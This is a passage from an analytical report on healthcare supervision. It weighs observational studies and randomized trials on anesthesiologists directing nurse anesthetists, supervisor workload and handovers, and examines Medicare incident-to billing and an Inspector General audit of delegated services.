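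Silber gave two answers. The first was that the study counted a whole day as directed if an anesthesiologist directed any procedure that day, but this helps only when the procedures fell on the same day. The second, better answer was that adding a variable for multiple procedures to the model had not changed the results.

Another concern was that undirected cases tended to come from smaller hospitals with less specialized equipment. The patients were also more likely to have heart failure or an irregular heartbeat, and to have arrived through the emergency room. Silber reported that the results held after adjusting for each individual hospital, after excluding emergencies, and after adding the physiological measurements that Pennsylvania collects on hospital patients. Adjusting for each hospital is a strong check because it largely compares patients treated in the same place. It doesn't account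 for anesthesiologists taking the more promising patients within a hospital, though the physiological data should account for some of that.

Restricting the analysis to cases with an anesthesia bill did not change the results either, which is some reassurance that the missing bills did not distort them. But only about 9,000 undirected cases remained, so chance could move their death rate by about 4 per 1,000 in either direction.

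Silber's work grew out of an $88,000 grant to study whether board certification affects outcomes. The grant came from the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies anesthesiologists. Silber testified that the board had not directly requested the analysis of medical direction.

At the hearing, Silber was confident that the difference came from the anesthesiologist's direction rather than the hospital, but also said, "Mine is not the definitive study." The policy brief that followed in October was more cautious, leaving open whether the cause was billing anomalies, care after surgery, or the nature and quality of physician oversight. Two decades later, the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *MFTM Research Summary February 2021 Update* (2021) described the study as "long considered the gold standard" and stated that anesthesiologists had "prevented almost seven deaths" per 1,000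 cases with complications. Silber's own list of possible explanations is a fairer account of the association the study found.

### Rescue or prevention

If every death follows some complication, the death rate is the product of two other rates:

deaths per patient = complications per patient × deaths per complication

In Silber's data, patients had complications at the same rate whether or not an anesthesiologist directed their care, but those who had complications died more often without that direction. Taken at face value, this suggests that direction helps patients survive complications but does not prevent them.

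This matters for designing supervision because medical direction combines preventive steps with steps that help when something goes wrong. If the benefit comes from rescue, a supervisor who approves an excellent plan and then becomes unreachable has skipped the useful part. In that case, requiring supervisors to stay available would protect patients better than requiring them to sign off on plans.

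However, the evidence that anesthesiologists prevent no complications is poor, partly for a reason Silber gave. Fallacaro had argued that equal complication rates showed equal quality, since complications are much more common than deaths and more closely tied to the anesthetist's own work. Silber answered that Medicare claims record complications too imprecisely to measure quality, and that complication rates are better treated as a sign of how ill the patients were. If the data are that imprecise, they also can't show that anesthesiologists prevent no complications.

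Poor recording can also distort the failure-to-rescue rate, which is the share of patients with complications who die. Suppose two hospitals provide identical care, and each has 400 surgical patients with complications, 36 of whom die. The first hospital records all 400 cases, so its rate is 9%. The second records only the 320 most serious cases, so its rate appears to be 11%.

Silber argues that the measure depends less on how sick patients were to begin with, and more on the provider's skill, than overall mortality does. That may be right when hospitals record complications equally well. The overall death rate, which does not depend on how complications are coded, was also higher. The rescue explanation is plausible, but it needs support from data in patients' charts.

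### Studies that found no difference

Pine and colleagues tried to avoid the problems in Silber's classification. They used Medicare claims from 22 states for 1995 to 1997 and limited the study to eight common operations, including knee replacement and gallbladder removal. They excluded emergencies and cases where the bills did not make clear who gave the anesthetic. These exclusions reduced the 586,422 eligible cases to 404,194. The foundation of the American Association of Nurse Anesthetists paid for part of the work.

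The next table compares the number of patients who died in the hospital with the number predicted from their health, operation and hospital.

| Who gave the anesthetic | Cases | Deaths | Predicted deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologist alone | 134,335 | 604 | 581.6 | 1.04 |
| Nurse anesthetist alone | 33,151 | 151 | 146.5 | 1.03 |
| Team | 236,708 | 796 | 822.9 | 0.97 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but there were too few deaths to support the authors' conclusion that the type of provider does not affect deaths in the hospital for these operations. With 151 deaths among patients of nurse anesthetists working alone, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.87 to 1.19. The 8% increase in Silber's study is well within that range.

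The study does show that the absolute risk must be much smaller for routine surgery. Only 0.38% of these patients died, about a tenth of the 30-day rate in Pennsylvania. An 8% increase would add roughly 0.3 deaths per 1,000 patients among them, rather than 2.5.

In the 171 hospitals that used all three arrangements, teams had 115 deaths where the model predicted 135, anesthesiologists working alone had 108 against a predicted 91, and nurse anesthetists working alone had 46 against a predicted 35. Deaths were lower than predicted with two anesthesia professionals and higher with one, whichever profession that one belonged to. The paper does not comment on this pattern, which was picked out afterward from small numbers. The hospitals may also have assigned patients to teams for reasons not recorded in the claims. Still, the pattern raises the possibility that having a second person matters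 more than that person's profession.

A study of childbirth compared whole hospitals, which avoids bias from how each hospital assigns patients to anesthesia providers. It covered 1,141,641 obstetric patients at 369 hospitals in six states in 2002. Anesthesia complications occurred in 0.27% of patients at hospitals that used only anesthesiologists and in 0.23% at hospitals that used only nurse anesthetists. Rates at hospitals that used both ranged from 0.24% to 0.37%, and none of these rates differed significantly from the rate at anesthesiologist-only hospitals. The results for other complications and for deaths were similar.

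AANA funded that study and announced its result as proof of equal safety before the article was in print, as the American Society of Anesthesiologists complained in *Health Services Research, March 2010* (2010). The finding still deserves some weight because the sample was so large. But women with dangerous pregnancies often go to large hospitals, which are more likely to have anesthesiologists, and the adjustments may not have removed that difference. Deaths in childbirth are also so rare that even a million patients include few to compare.

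Negrusa and colleagues used 5.7 million anesthesia cases to test whether the odds of an anesthesia complication varied with state law on nurse anesthetists' practice, or with whether a nurse anesthetist, an anesthesiologist or a team gave the anesthetic. *Effect of practice restriction, physician supervision on anesthesia patient safety* (Mathias, 2016) reports that neither made a difference, but that patients' characteristics, their other illnesses and the procedure did.

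Negrusa's results do not directly contradict Silber's, because Silber also found no difference in complications. If supervision mainly helps patients survive complications, a study that counts complications would miss the benefit, even with millions of cases. Negrusa's results are better evidence against the idea that supervision prevents anesthesia complications. But the comparison by state law has the same weakness as the opt-out studies, because the law may change little about who is in the room.

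### Changing the assistant and keeping the supervisor

Another study design compares different clinicians working under the same type of supervisor. Some anesthesiologists direct anesthesiologist assistants as well as nurse anesthetists. Assistants can enter training with any bachelor's degree and the required science courses, and they need no nursing experience. They must work under an anesthesiologist, and in 2018 only 16 states and the District of Columbia allowed them to practice.

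ASA paid for a comparison of the two, published that year, and employed one of its four authors. The funding agreement gave the Stanford researchers on the team the final say over the design and publication. The team used Medicare claims for 443,098 inpatient operations from 2004 to 2011, including 21,868 that involved an anesthesiologist assistant.

To reduce the effect of patient selection, the researchers relied on daily variation in staffing. Assistants take vacations, call in sick and often work fewer than five days a week, so a patient's chance of having an assistant depends partly on the day of surgery, which should have little to do with the patient's health. The researchers had no access to staff schedules, so they used the share of the hospital's operations that day that involved assistants. This measure could mislead if hospitals scheduled simpler operations on days when more assistants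 were working.

Adjusted mortality was 1.6% with assistants and 1.7% with nurse anesthetists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ranged from 3 fewer to 1 more death per 1,000 patients with assistants. Length of stay and spending were also nearly the same.

The researchers suggested that physician supervision and team structure may even out any differences between the two professions. That is possible, but the result would look the same if the two were equally good to begin with. Every patient in the study had a supervised anesthetist, so the study can't show what the supervision contributed. The claims data also did not record how many rooms each anesthesiologist was covering.

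### What the reviews concluded

In 2014, reviewers at Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, found six studies comparing physician and non-physician anesthesia providers and could not conclude that either was superior. AANA's fact sheet on quality of care presents this as a lack of evidence for the physicians' claims, but it is also a lack of evidence that the two are equivalent.

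The evidence had barely improved by the time of a worldwide review by Bognini, Oko and colleagues (2023), *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally*. The review searched for studies from 2008 to early 2022 in which someone with less training took over work that a physician or specialist would normally do. Only five of the 40 included studies dealt with anesthesia, and their findings conflicted. The only randomized trial among the 40 was about hernia repair in Sierra Leone.

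More insurance claims data are unlikely to settle this. The studies' findings conflict less than the two professions' positions, because most of the "no difference" results are compatible with a modest benefit from an anesthesiologist, and the Pennsylvania result is compatible with no benefit if its adjustments missed something. Having nurse anesthetists work without an anesthesiologist in routine surgery seems unlikely to cause large harm.

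### How many rooms one anesthesiologist covers

All of these studies treat supervision as something a patient either has or lacks. But supervisor load, the number of cases a supervisor covers at the same time, also varies. Medicare uses the same category for an anesthesiologist directing one operation and one directing four.

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) examined patient outcomes within that range. The study covered major inpatient operations, excluding heart surgery, on 578,815 adults at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The National Institutes of Health helped fund it. According to the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*, the analysis focused on anesthesiologists directing nurse anesthetists, with little involvement by residents.

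Electronic records showed when each anesthesiologist signed in and out of each case, which is much better evidence of load than a bill. The researchers used these times to calculate a time-weighted average load for each operation. If an anesthesiologist covered two rooms for the first two hours of a three-hour operation and four rooms for the last hour, the load would be (2 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 3, or about 2.7.

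They then matched patients on their health, their operation and characteristics of their hospital. The outcome was death within 30 days or a major cardiac, respiratory, gastrointestinal, urinary, bleeding or infectious complication.

| Average number of overlapping operations | Patients | Death or major complication | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | 1.00 (reference) |
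| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01–1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09–1.21) |

Another 48,555 patients had an anesthesiologist who covered only their operation.

The risk rises by 0.69 percentage points between the lowest and highest loads in the table. If the load caused this rise, about one in 145 patients treated at the highest load, and one in 525 at the middle load, died or had a major complication because of it. The middle group is more than three times as large as the highest-load group, so the two would have had similar numbers of affected patients, about 410 at the middle load and 460 at the highest.

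The university's announcement says that higher loads "led to" more harm, but the study was observational, so the difference may not be causal. Patients whose anesthesiologist was covering four rooms may have differed in other ways. A hospital that assigns each anesthesiologist more rooms may also be short of ward nurses, and the busiest days for anesthesiologists are probably busy for other staff too.

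By a rough calculation, unrecorded differences between patients could explain the increase at the middle load much more easily than the increase at the highest load. Suppose an unrecorded problem, such as frailty, doubles a patient's risk and affects 20% of patients at the lowest load in the table. To produce the whole increase at the highest load, it would have to affect about 36% of patients there, even after matching, which is possible but would be a surprisingly large imbalance. At the middle load, 24% or 25% would be enough.

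Some selection probably runs in the other direction. Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist at Michigan who worked on the study, said that covering four rooms "should be reserved for situations where we think it's safe". If anesthesiologists elsewhere follow that advice, patients whose anesthesiologists cover the most rooms should be lower-risk, and the study may understate the harm.

Because the outcome combines deaths and complications, it also can't show whether a busy supervisor prevents fewer problems or responds to them more slowly, which leaves Silber's idea about rescue untested.

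The Michigan researchers called for others to replicate their work. *The impact of an anesthesia residency teaching service on anesthesia-controlled time* (Lynch, Mongan and Hoefnagel, 2024) used data from one Florida health system that contributes to the same registry, but addressed a different question. It compared anesthesiologists working alone with those supervising either two residents or two or three nurse anesthetists or assistants. Across 15,084 elective operations in 2020 and 2021, it found no clinically significant differences in deaths or in heart, lung or kidney complications.

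The Florida study is weak evidence about the result from Burns and colleagues, because none of its anesthesiologists was assigned four rooms, where Burns and colleagues found most of the extra risk. Only 939 patients in the Florida study had an anesthesiologist working alone. The comparison is also largely between two hospitals, because 93.5% of those operations took place at a community hospital, while 93.3% of the residents' cases were at the main medical center.

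### When two patients need the same supervisor

A higher load could do harm because two patients may need the anesthesiologist at once. In *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, Epstein and Dexter (2012) measured how often that would happen, using a year of records from 24 operating rooms at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia, where Epstein worked.

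The researchers first defined the "critical portions" of a case, during which an anesthesiologist should be with the patient. These included induction, emergence, turning the patient over, placing certain nerve blocks, and dangerous changes in the patient's condition, such as blood oxygen below 90% for two minutes. For each minute of the day, they then compared the number of rooms in a critical portion with the number of anesthesiologists available at a given supervision ratio.

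With one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, there would have been too few on 35% of days. On those days, more than 12 of the 24 rooms needed an anesthesiologist at the same time for at least five minutes. Shortages would have been much more common with one anesthesiologist for every three rooms. The calculation was deliberately conservative, since it let any free anesthesiologist cover for any other and left out many events that would normally prompt a call for help.

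The staffing ratio would have produced these lapses, but the study did not observe whether an anesthesiologist was actually missing. Sometimes a lapse would only make a patient wait, which is harmless before anesthesia begins but not when the patient's oxygen is falling.

Simple probability explains why the problem grows faster than the number of rooms. Suppose each of n rooms needs the anesthesiologist for a fraction p of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two rooms need the same person at a given moment is

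1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The table applies this to an anesthesiologist working without help. The two values of p are illustrative, one for a quiet part of the day and one for the start of the morning.

| Rooms covered | Each room needs the physician 15% of the time | Each room needs the physician 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 36% |
| 3 | 6% | 65% |
| 4 | 11% | 82% |

Going from two rooms to four doubles the work but makes a conflict about five times as likely in the quiet period. In the morning, conflicts are common even with two rooms, because most of the first patients of the day are anesthetized at about the same time. Epstein and Dexter found that conflicts peaked before 8 a.m., as an earlier French simulation by Paoletti and Marty had predicted. In the simulation, lapses were also less likely in larger surgical suites, where more colleagues can help, and one unassigned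 "floater" anesthesiologist greatly reduced the risk.

Emergencies made up only about 15% of the critical minutes in the Philadelphia records. The rest were planned steps, which a hospital can schedule around. Epstein and Dexter recommended either staggering the first operations or bringing in more anesthesiologists at the start of the day. On average, a first patient was ready for the surgical team about 22 minutes after entering the operating room, so even a modest stagger would keep many inductions from overlapping. Medicare's limit of four cases is the same all day, although four rooms that are manageable at noon can be impossible to supervise properly at 7:30 in the morning.

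## What randomized trials of closer supervision found

A randomized trial avoids the main weakness of the surgical comparisons because it assigns patients to closer supervision by chance, so doctors can't steer the sickest into one group. But nobody seems to have run such a trial on the anesthesia tiers. All six studies in Cochrane's *Physician anaesthetists versus nurse anaesthetists for surgical patients* were observational, and the worldwide review by Bognini and colleagues found no randomized trial of anesthesia up to early 2022. The closest evidence comes from trials that varied how senior doctors supervised or advised others on hospital wards, in intensive care and in operating rooms.

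### Why there is no trial of the anesthesia tiers

Consent is one obstacle to a randomized trial. When Medicare proposed an outcomes study in 2001, a commenter asked whether patients should have to give informed consent to care without an anesthesiologist. CMS replied in its final opt-out rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001), that it was not proposing any demonstration that would affect patients' choice of anesthesia professional. It planned to collect data on the arrangements hospitals already used. The law is another obstacle, because a hospital in a state that has not opted out would violate a Medicare condition by assigning patients to an unsupervised nurse anesthetist.

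Deaths caused by anesthesia are so rare that a trial would need about 6 million patients in each group to detect a doubling of the rate the Institute of Medicine reported.

A trial that counts all deaths within 30 days needs far fewer patients. At Pennsylvania's death rate of about 3.5%, roughly 87,000 patients per group would be enough to detect the excess of 2.5 deaths per 1,000 that Silber reported. Several large hospitals together could plausibly enroll that many. King, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes*, randomized almost 72,000 surgical patients at a single center in three and a half years.

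### Attending physicians on rounds

Attending physicians are the senior doctors responsible for a resident's patients. Kathleen Finn, a physician, told Physician's Weekly that more of them were joining residents' daily work rounds "under the assumption that increased supervision is better". Finn, Metlay and colleagues tested that assumption over nine months on the general medical service of a large teaching hospital (*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, 2018).

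In the trial by Finn and colleagues, each of 22 attendings worked under both arrangements in random order, so differences between attendings should largely cancel out. Under closer supervision, the attending joined rounds for all patients, including those already on the ward. Under standard supervision, the attending still supervised residents directly on new admissions, met them later in the day to discuss the other patients, and was available in between. Everyone supervised was a trainee, and even standard supervision gave them a good deal of help.

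The researchers counted 107.6 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision (95% interval 85.8 to 133.7) and 91.1 under closer supervision (76.9 to 104.0). That is 15% fewer errors, but if closer supervision had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests the true effect could be anywhere from 44 fewer errors per 1,000 patient-days to 11 more. With 1,259 patients, the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about 39 or more, over a third of all errors. The result is inconclusive, though the best estimate is a worthwhile improvement.

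The effect on the junior doctors was clearer. Rounds on established patients averaged 202 minutes under both arrangements, but interns, who are in their first year of training, spoke for 55 minutes when an attending was there and 64 when not. The trial didn't measure who made the decisions, but 72% of interns reported feeling autonomous with an attending on rounds, compared with 91% without one. Among the more senior residents, 58% felt autonomous with an attending and 97% without one.

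Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they took part. The error counts neither confirm nor refute that impression.

Having less autonomy in training could affect how well residents treat patients once they work alone. Halpern and Detsky (2014) argued in *Graded autonomy in medical education* that researchers should also follow the future patients of doctors who trained under different levels of supervision. They wanted regulators to encourage such comparisons before imposing "one rigid standard on the basis of conjecture alone". Finn's trial couldn't make this comparison because it ended long before its interns were practicing independently.

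### On the unit or on the phone

*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to testing presence against availability. For a year, the researchers randomly assigned each week in a 24-bed intensive care unit (ICU) at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania to one of two staffing arrangements from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In some weeks, an intensivist, a physician who specializes in intensive care, was on the unit all night. In the others, the daytime intensivists and the fellows training under them were available by phone.

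Three residents were on the unit every night under both arrangements. They were expected to review every new admission and critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour, by phone if necessary, so trainees had support even under the looser arrangement. On nights with that arrangement, the intensivists at home took a median of two calls, as did the fellows. Intensivists on site reported evaluating a median of four new patients and two existing ones per night, so trainees did get more supervision when an intensivist was present.

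Having an intensivist on site made no measurable difference to the 1,598 patients. The main outcome was how quickly they left the ICU, measured as a ratio where a figure above 1 favors having the intensivist there. The ratio was 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.09. The trial had an 86% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.2, and the interval makes anything above 1.09 unlikely. In the ICU, 19% of patients died with an intensivist on site and 18% without. Kerlin and colleagues also found no benefit among the sickest patients, those who arrived at night, or those treated when the residents were least experienced.

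The trial's two arms differed in more than the intensivist's distance from the unit. The intensivist on site took over primary responsibility for the night, whereas the one at home already knew the patients from the day. Kerlin and colleagues suggested that this break in continuity might have harmed some patients while others benefited. They also thought a unit that already had intensivists during the day might have little left to improve.

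Earlier observational research supports that second explanation. In a study of 49 American ICUs that Kerlin and colleagues describe, having an intensivist on site at night was associated with lower mortality in units where intensivists did not routinely treat patients by day, but not in units where they did. Intensivists did routinely treat patients by day in the Pennsylvania unit, so the trial's result is consistent with the study's findings. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*, a narrative review, also cites a fall in deaths among premature babies after a neonatal unit introduced on-site cover by a specialist or fellow.

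How much a supervisor's physical presence adds probably depends on who else is there. Telephone backup seems to have worked well enough for three residents in a well-staffed ICU, but that is little reassurance about an imaging center where a technician gives contrast while the supervising physician is on video. None of these trials tested an arrangement like that.

### Remote specialists as an extra layer

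Two recent trials tested remote support for clinicians who were mostly not trainees. *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (Pereira, Noritomi and dos Santos, 2024) randomized 30 ICUs in Brazilian public hospitals. In half, a remote intensivist led video rounds with the local team every weekday, and the hospitals received treatment protocols and monthly feedback. The other half continued with usual care. According to ISGlobal, a research institute involved in the trial, no large study had previously tested whether such programs improve patient outcomes.

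These units seemed promising for finding a benefit because none had structured daily rounds led by their own intensivist, though both groups had physicians on site. Patients in the units with remote rounds stayed about 8% longer after adjustment, but the interval ran from 5% shorter to 24% longer. Local teams accepted 74% of the remote recommendations, so ignored advice alone can't explain the lack of improvement. However, rounds happened on only 68% of eligible days, and most patients were admitted after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

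In the trial by King and colleagues, a remote team watched live data from operating rooms and advised the anesthesia staff in half of them. The team reviewed about a third of its assigned cases and sent alerts for 6% of the patients. For ethical reasons, it also called the other operating rooms when a patient seemed to be in imminent danger. Both groups of patients had the usual anesthesia team, in a hospital that already used medical direction. Deaths, respiratory failure, kidney injury and delirium were about equally common in the two groups.

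The next table shows the safety results as events per 1,000 patients, or per 1,000 patient-days for errors. The last column gives the approximate 95% range for the effect of closer supervision or added support.

| Trial | Outcome | Usual or looser arm | Closer or supported arm | Plausible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn and colleagues | Medical errors | 107.6 | 91.1 | 44 fewer to 11 more |
| Kerlin and colleagues | Deaths in the ICU | 179 | 188 | 18 fewer to 50 more |
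| Pereira and colleagues | Deaths in the hospital | 402 | 416 | 42 fewer to 19 more, after adjustment |
| King and colleagues | Deaths within 30 days | 17.7 | 17.8 | 2.3 fewer to 2.8 more |

The two ICU trials could have missed benefits that any hospital would want, such as 18 or 42 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The surgical trial was much more precise, but the remote team reviewed the cases of only a third of its patients. If the team could help only those patients, the trial could have missed a benefit of nearly 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 among them.

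A bigger limitation for the anesthesia debate is that the less supervised group in every trial still had substantial backup. The results give hospitals a reason to doubt that adding another layer of supervision will help much, but they don't show that removing the existing layer is safe. None of the trials compared nurse anesthetists working independently with those working under an anesthesiologist.

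### Handovers as a check on observational studies

Trials can also help readers judge the observational evidence by showing how far such studies go wrong on a similar question. One example is anesthesia handovers, in which one anesthesiologist replaces another during an operation and may miss something important. Researchers have studied handovers with the same kinds of hospital records, and often the same outcomes, as they use to study supervision.

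The observational studies can't easily show whether handovers cause harm, because long operations tend to be riskier and are more likely to outlast somebody's shift. A complication can also prolong an operation until the next shift arrives, in which case the harm came before the handover. Most of the studies adjust for the length of the operation, but that can't fully separate cause from effect.

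Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, combined 14 studies, 13 of them observational, covering more than a million patients. They reported a relative risk of 1.44 with a handover (95% interval 1.23 to 1.69) for the combined outcome of death or complications.

The one randomized trial, HandiCAP, found no such harm. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, the researchers assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German centers to have a handover or not. The patients had serious health problems and were having major operations expected to last at least two hours. An attending anesthesiologist covering three or four rooms supervised the anesthesiologist in the room, who could be a trainee or a specialist. The researchers specified what information to pass on but let staff do so in their usual way. The trial didn't include nights or weekends,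 when tired staff might make worse handovers.

The odds ratio for death, readmission or a serious complication within 30 days was 0.89, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.10, so an increase close to 44% is very unlikely, at least for daytime operations like these.

The pooled figure of 1.44 also doesn't fit the eight studies behind it. Zou and colleagues list adjusted results between 0.89 and 1.09 for six of them. The result for a seventh, with only 927 patients, was 1.44. For the eighth, a large Canadian study, the review lists separate results for death, readmission and complications, ranging from 1.18 to 1.45. The simple average of the first seven is about 1.06, and no sensible weighting of all eight would give 1.44. Perhaps the review pooled unadjusted numbers by mistake. Whatever the cause, comparing 1.44 with HandiCAP's result overstates how badly the observational studies did.

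The two largest American studies with a significant result found increases in odds of 8% and 9%, with intervals of only a few points either side. HandiCAP can't rule out increases of that size, since its interval reaches 1.10. A study of a million patients can find a statistically significant 8% difference without showing what caused it, and a trial of 1,800 is too small to confirm or rule out an effect that small.

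Silber's 8% increase in deaths without an anesthesiologist's direction falls in the same range. So does the 4% increase that Burns and colleagues found when anesthesiologists covered between two and three operations. Both increases could be real, but they are small enough that unmeasured differences between patients could explain them. The 15% increase at the highest load is harder to explain this way. Such differences could also hide a real benefit in studies that found no difference, if anesthesiologists take the sicker patients.

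Supervisor load would be a good subject for the next trial. Medicare lets an anesthesiologist direct either two or four operations at once, so a hospital could randomize the number without withdrawing supervision from anyone. Detecting the difference that Burns and colleagues reported between the lowest and highest loads would require about 17,000 patients in each group, and somewhat more because some patients would share an anesthesiologist. The total would probably still be smaller than the number King and colleagues enrolled.

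## What billing records and audits show about supervision on paper

Researchers in those trials knew which patients had closer supervision because they had assigned it. Outside a trial, finding out who supervised whom usually means working from bills. Silber had trouble with this in Pennsylvania, where most of the undirected cases had no separate anesthesia bill. Supervision of ordinary office visits is even harder to trace, because a Medicare claim can carry a physician's number even if the physician never saw the patient that day, and nothing on the claim shows this.

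Billing records can show whether outsiders can observe supervision. They are not evidence about whether it protects patients, because researchers have used them to count visits, credentials and dollars, not injuries or deaths.

### How incident-to billing works

Suppose a physician diagnoses a patient with high blood pressure and prescribes a drug. Three months later, the patient comes back and sees only a nurse practitioner, a nurse with graduate training who can diagnose and prescribe. The practice can bill the second visit under the nurse practitioner's own number. It can also bill the visit as "incident to" the physician's service, under the supervising physician's number, if it meets the conditions in 42 CFR 410.26, CMS's *Services and supplies incident to a physician's professional services*. The main ones are:

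- The work is an integral but incidental part of a physician's own diagnosis or treatment of the patient.
- Physicians' offices commonly provide this kind of service, either free or as part of the physician's bill.
- The visit takes place outside a hospital or skilled nursing facility.
- The worker meets any state requirements, including licensing.
- A physician provides direct supervision, which live video now satisfies for most services. Behavioral health and some care management need only general supervision.

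The supervising physician need not be the one treating the patient, but only the supervising physician may bill.

New patients don't qualify because the visit has to be incidental to something a physician has already done. Pharmacists can also work this way, and *The Fermi problem*, a paper on Medicare billing in Florida, describes how. For example, the physician assesses the patient, diagnoses an irregular heartbeat and starts a blood thinner before the pharmacist can take over the follow-up. An existing patient with a new problem doesn't qualify either.

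Hospitals are excluded probably because they pay their own staff. The underlying law describes services that a physician's office would normally include in its own bill, whereas a hospital bills separately for its staff's services.

### Closer supervision pays more

Medicare pays 85% of the physician rate when nurse practitioners or physician assistants bill under their own names, and 100% when the same visit is billed as an incident-to service. The table uses a visit for which a physician would receive $100 and is based on a comparison in *Medicare payment policies for advanced practice registered nurses (APRNs) and physician assistants* (O'Donnell and Bloniarz, 2018).

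| | Nurse practitioner bills directly | Practice bills incident-to |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the claim | Nurse practitioner's | Supervising physician's |
| Supervision | General collaboration, or whatever state law requires | Direct supervision |
| Total payment | $85 | $100 |
| Patient's usual 20% share | $17 | $20 |

The practice earns about 18% more for the same work by claiming the closer tier. Pharmacists can't bill Medicare for these visits, so the alternative to incident-to payment may be no payment.

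Paying more for closer supervision is reasonable in principle, since a physician's time costs money, but the claim doesn't record the supervision. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports in *Improving Medicare's payment policies for Advanced Practice Registered Nurses and Physician Assistants* that an incident-to claim is indistinguishable from a claim for a visit the physician carried out in person. Anesthesia claims at least carry a code for medical direction.

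Suppose the only physician in an office leaves at 3 p.m. and the nurse practitioner sees one more patient at 4. If nobody was available to supervise, the correct claim pays $85, while the incorrect one pays $100 and looks like a claim for any other physician visit. An auditor would have to pick it out of millions of genuine claims, then find out where the physician was at 4 p.m. Since March 2020, even knowing the physician's location would not be enough, because the physician might have been available by video.

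### The Inspector General's audit

The most detailed study of these claims is *Prevalence and Qualifications of Nonphysicians Who Performed Medicare Physician Services* (2009), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the department that runs Medicare. Claims don't mark incident-to services, so the auditors couldn't sample them. Instead, they looked for days on which a physician had billed for more work than one person could do.

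Medicare's fee schedule lists the average physician time for each service. Using those times, the auditors found 18,403 "physician-days" in the first three months of 2007 on which Medicare had paid one physician for 24 or more hours of work. Such a day isn't a violation in itself, because Medicare sets no daily limit. The auditors drew 250 of these days at random and asked the physicians to state who had performed each service and to send proof of the staff's credentials. Nurses working for a contractor then checked the credentials against state law and Medicare's rules, and used their own judgment where the law had no relevant rule. The final sample covered 202 physicians and 228 days.

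Across all the physician-days, other staff performed an estimated 51% of the services. Unqualified staff performed an estimated 21% of that share (95% interval, 15% to 27%), or about 210,000 services in three months, for which Medicare allowed $12.6 million.

The problem was most common in rehabilitation therapy, where unqualified staff performed 49% of the services that physicians had not done themselves. For invasive services, which include blood draws and injections as well as surgery, the share was 7%. But among these invasive services, unqualified nurses and medical assistants performed 90% of the skin grafts, tissue rearrangements and complex wound repairs that physicians had left to others.

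The 21% is a share of the work that physicians delegated, and equals about 11% of everything they billed on those days. In a quarter of the "unqualified" services, the reviewers couldn't verify the worker's credentials from the paperwork. If all those workers were qualified, the 21% would fall to about 16%. On the other hand, the auditors dropped 15 physicians who did not respond in time, and some of them may have used unqualified workers more often.

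The sample is also very unusual, since only 3,165 physicians had such a day, or 0.4% of those who billed Medicare in that period. A physician who bills for more than 24 hours of work in a day almost certainly delegates more than most, so the 51% figure is weak evidence about ordinary practices. The HHS Office of Inspector General warned against projecting any of its results to all physicians. It also said it had no reason to believe the problems were unique to this group, which is a reasonable suspicion that the study did not establish.

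The audit didn't test supervision either. It examined who had done the work and whether they were qualified. The government reviewers questioned physicians line by line but did not read patients' records. The audit produced very little evidence about the supervisors and does not establish how often the required supervisor was available.

### The marker Medicare refused

CMS agreed to tighten the rule on who may do the work and to act on the improper claims, two of the auditors' three recommendations. At the time of the audit, the rule let physicians bill for services by any staff, licensed or not. Under the current regulation, staff must meet state requirements.

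CMS rejected the third proposal, which was to add a code to claims to identify services that the billing physician had not personally performed. It argued that physicians and staff often share a service, "making definition of a service not 'personally performed' operationally difficult". But it agreed that better data would be useful and promised to study the practical issues.

Medicare had already tried such a code. In 1996 it began a two-year project in Illinois, Maryland, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas that let practices add the letters "YR" to incident-to claims. Claims from 1998 showed at least $75 million of incident-to services in the five states, but because reporting was voluntary, nobody could tell how much was missing. CMS never extended the code to the rest of the country.

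CMS's objection is somewhat persuasive for visits in which a physician and a nurse practitioner both see the patient, but much less so for the many visits in which the nurse practitioner works alone. A practice must already decide whether a visit qualifies as incident-to before it bills under the physician's number, so with a code it would only have to record that decision. Auditors could use the code to choose which claims to check, although it wouldn't prove that a supervisor was available.

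### How researchers find the hidden visits

Claims don't mark incident-to visits, so researchers have had to infer which visits billed under a physician were performed by someone else. MedPAC did this by comparing hospital outpatient clinics with offices. Hospital clinics can't use incident-to billing, so their claims should show who did the work. Offices can use it, but not for new patients. Nurse practitioners billed a similar share of new-patient visits in both settings, but a much larger share of established-patient visits in hospital clinics than in offices.

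MedPAC attributed the difference to visits billed under a physician's number. For example, if nurse practitioners did the same share of follow-up visits in hospital clinics and offices, but billed 10% of them in clinics and 6% in offices, four in ten of their office visits would be missing from the bills under their own numbers. From the actual figures for 2016, MedPAC estimated that practices billed over 40% of nurse practitioners' follow-up office visits, and about 30% of physician assistants', under a physician's number. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that offices and hospital clinics divide follow-up work in the same way, which the match for new patients supports but can't prove.

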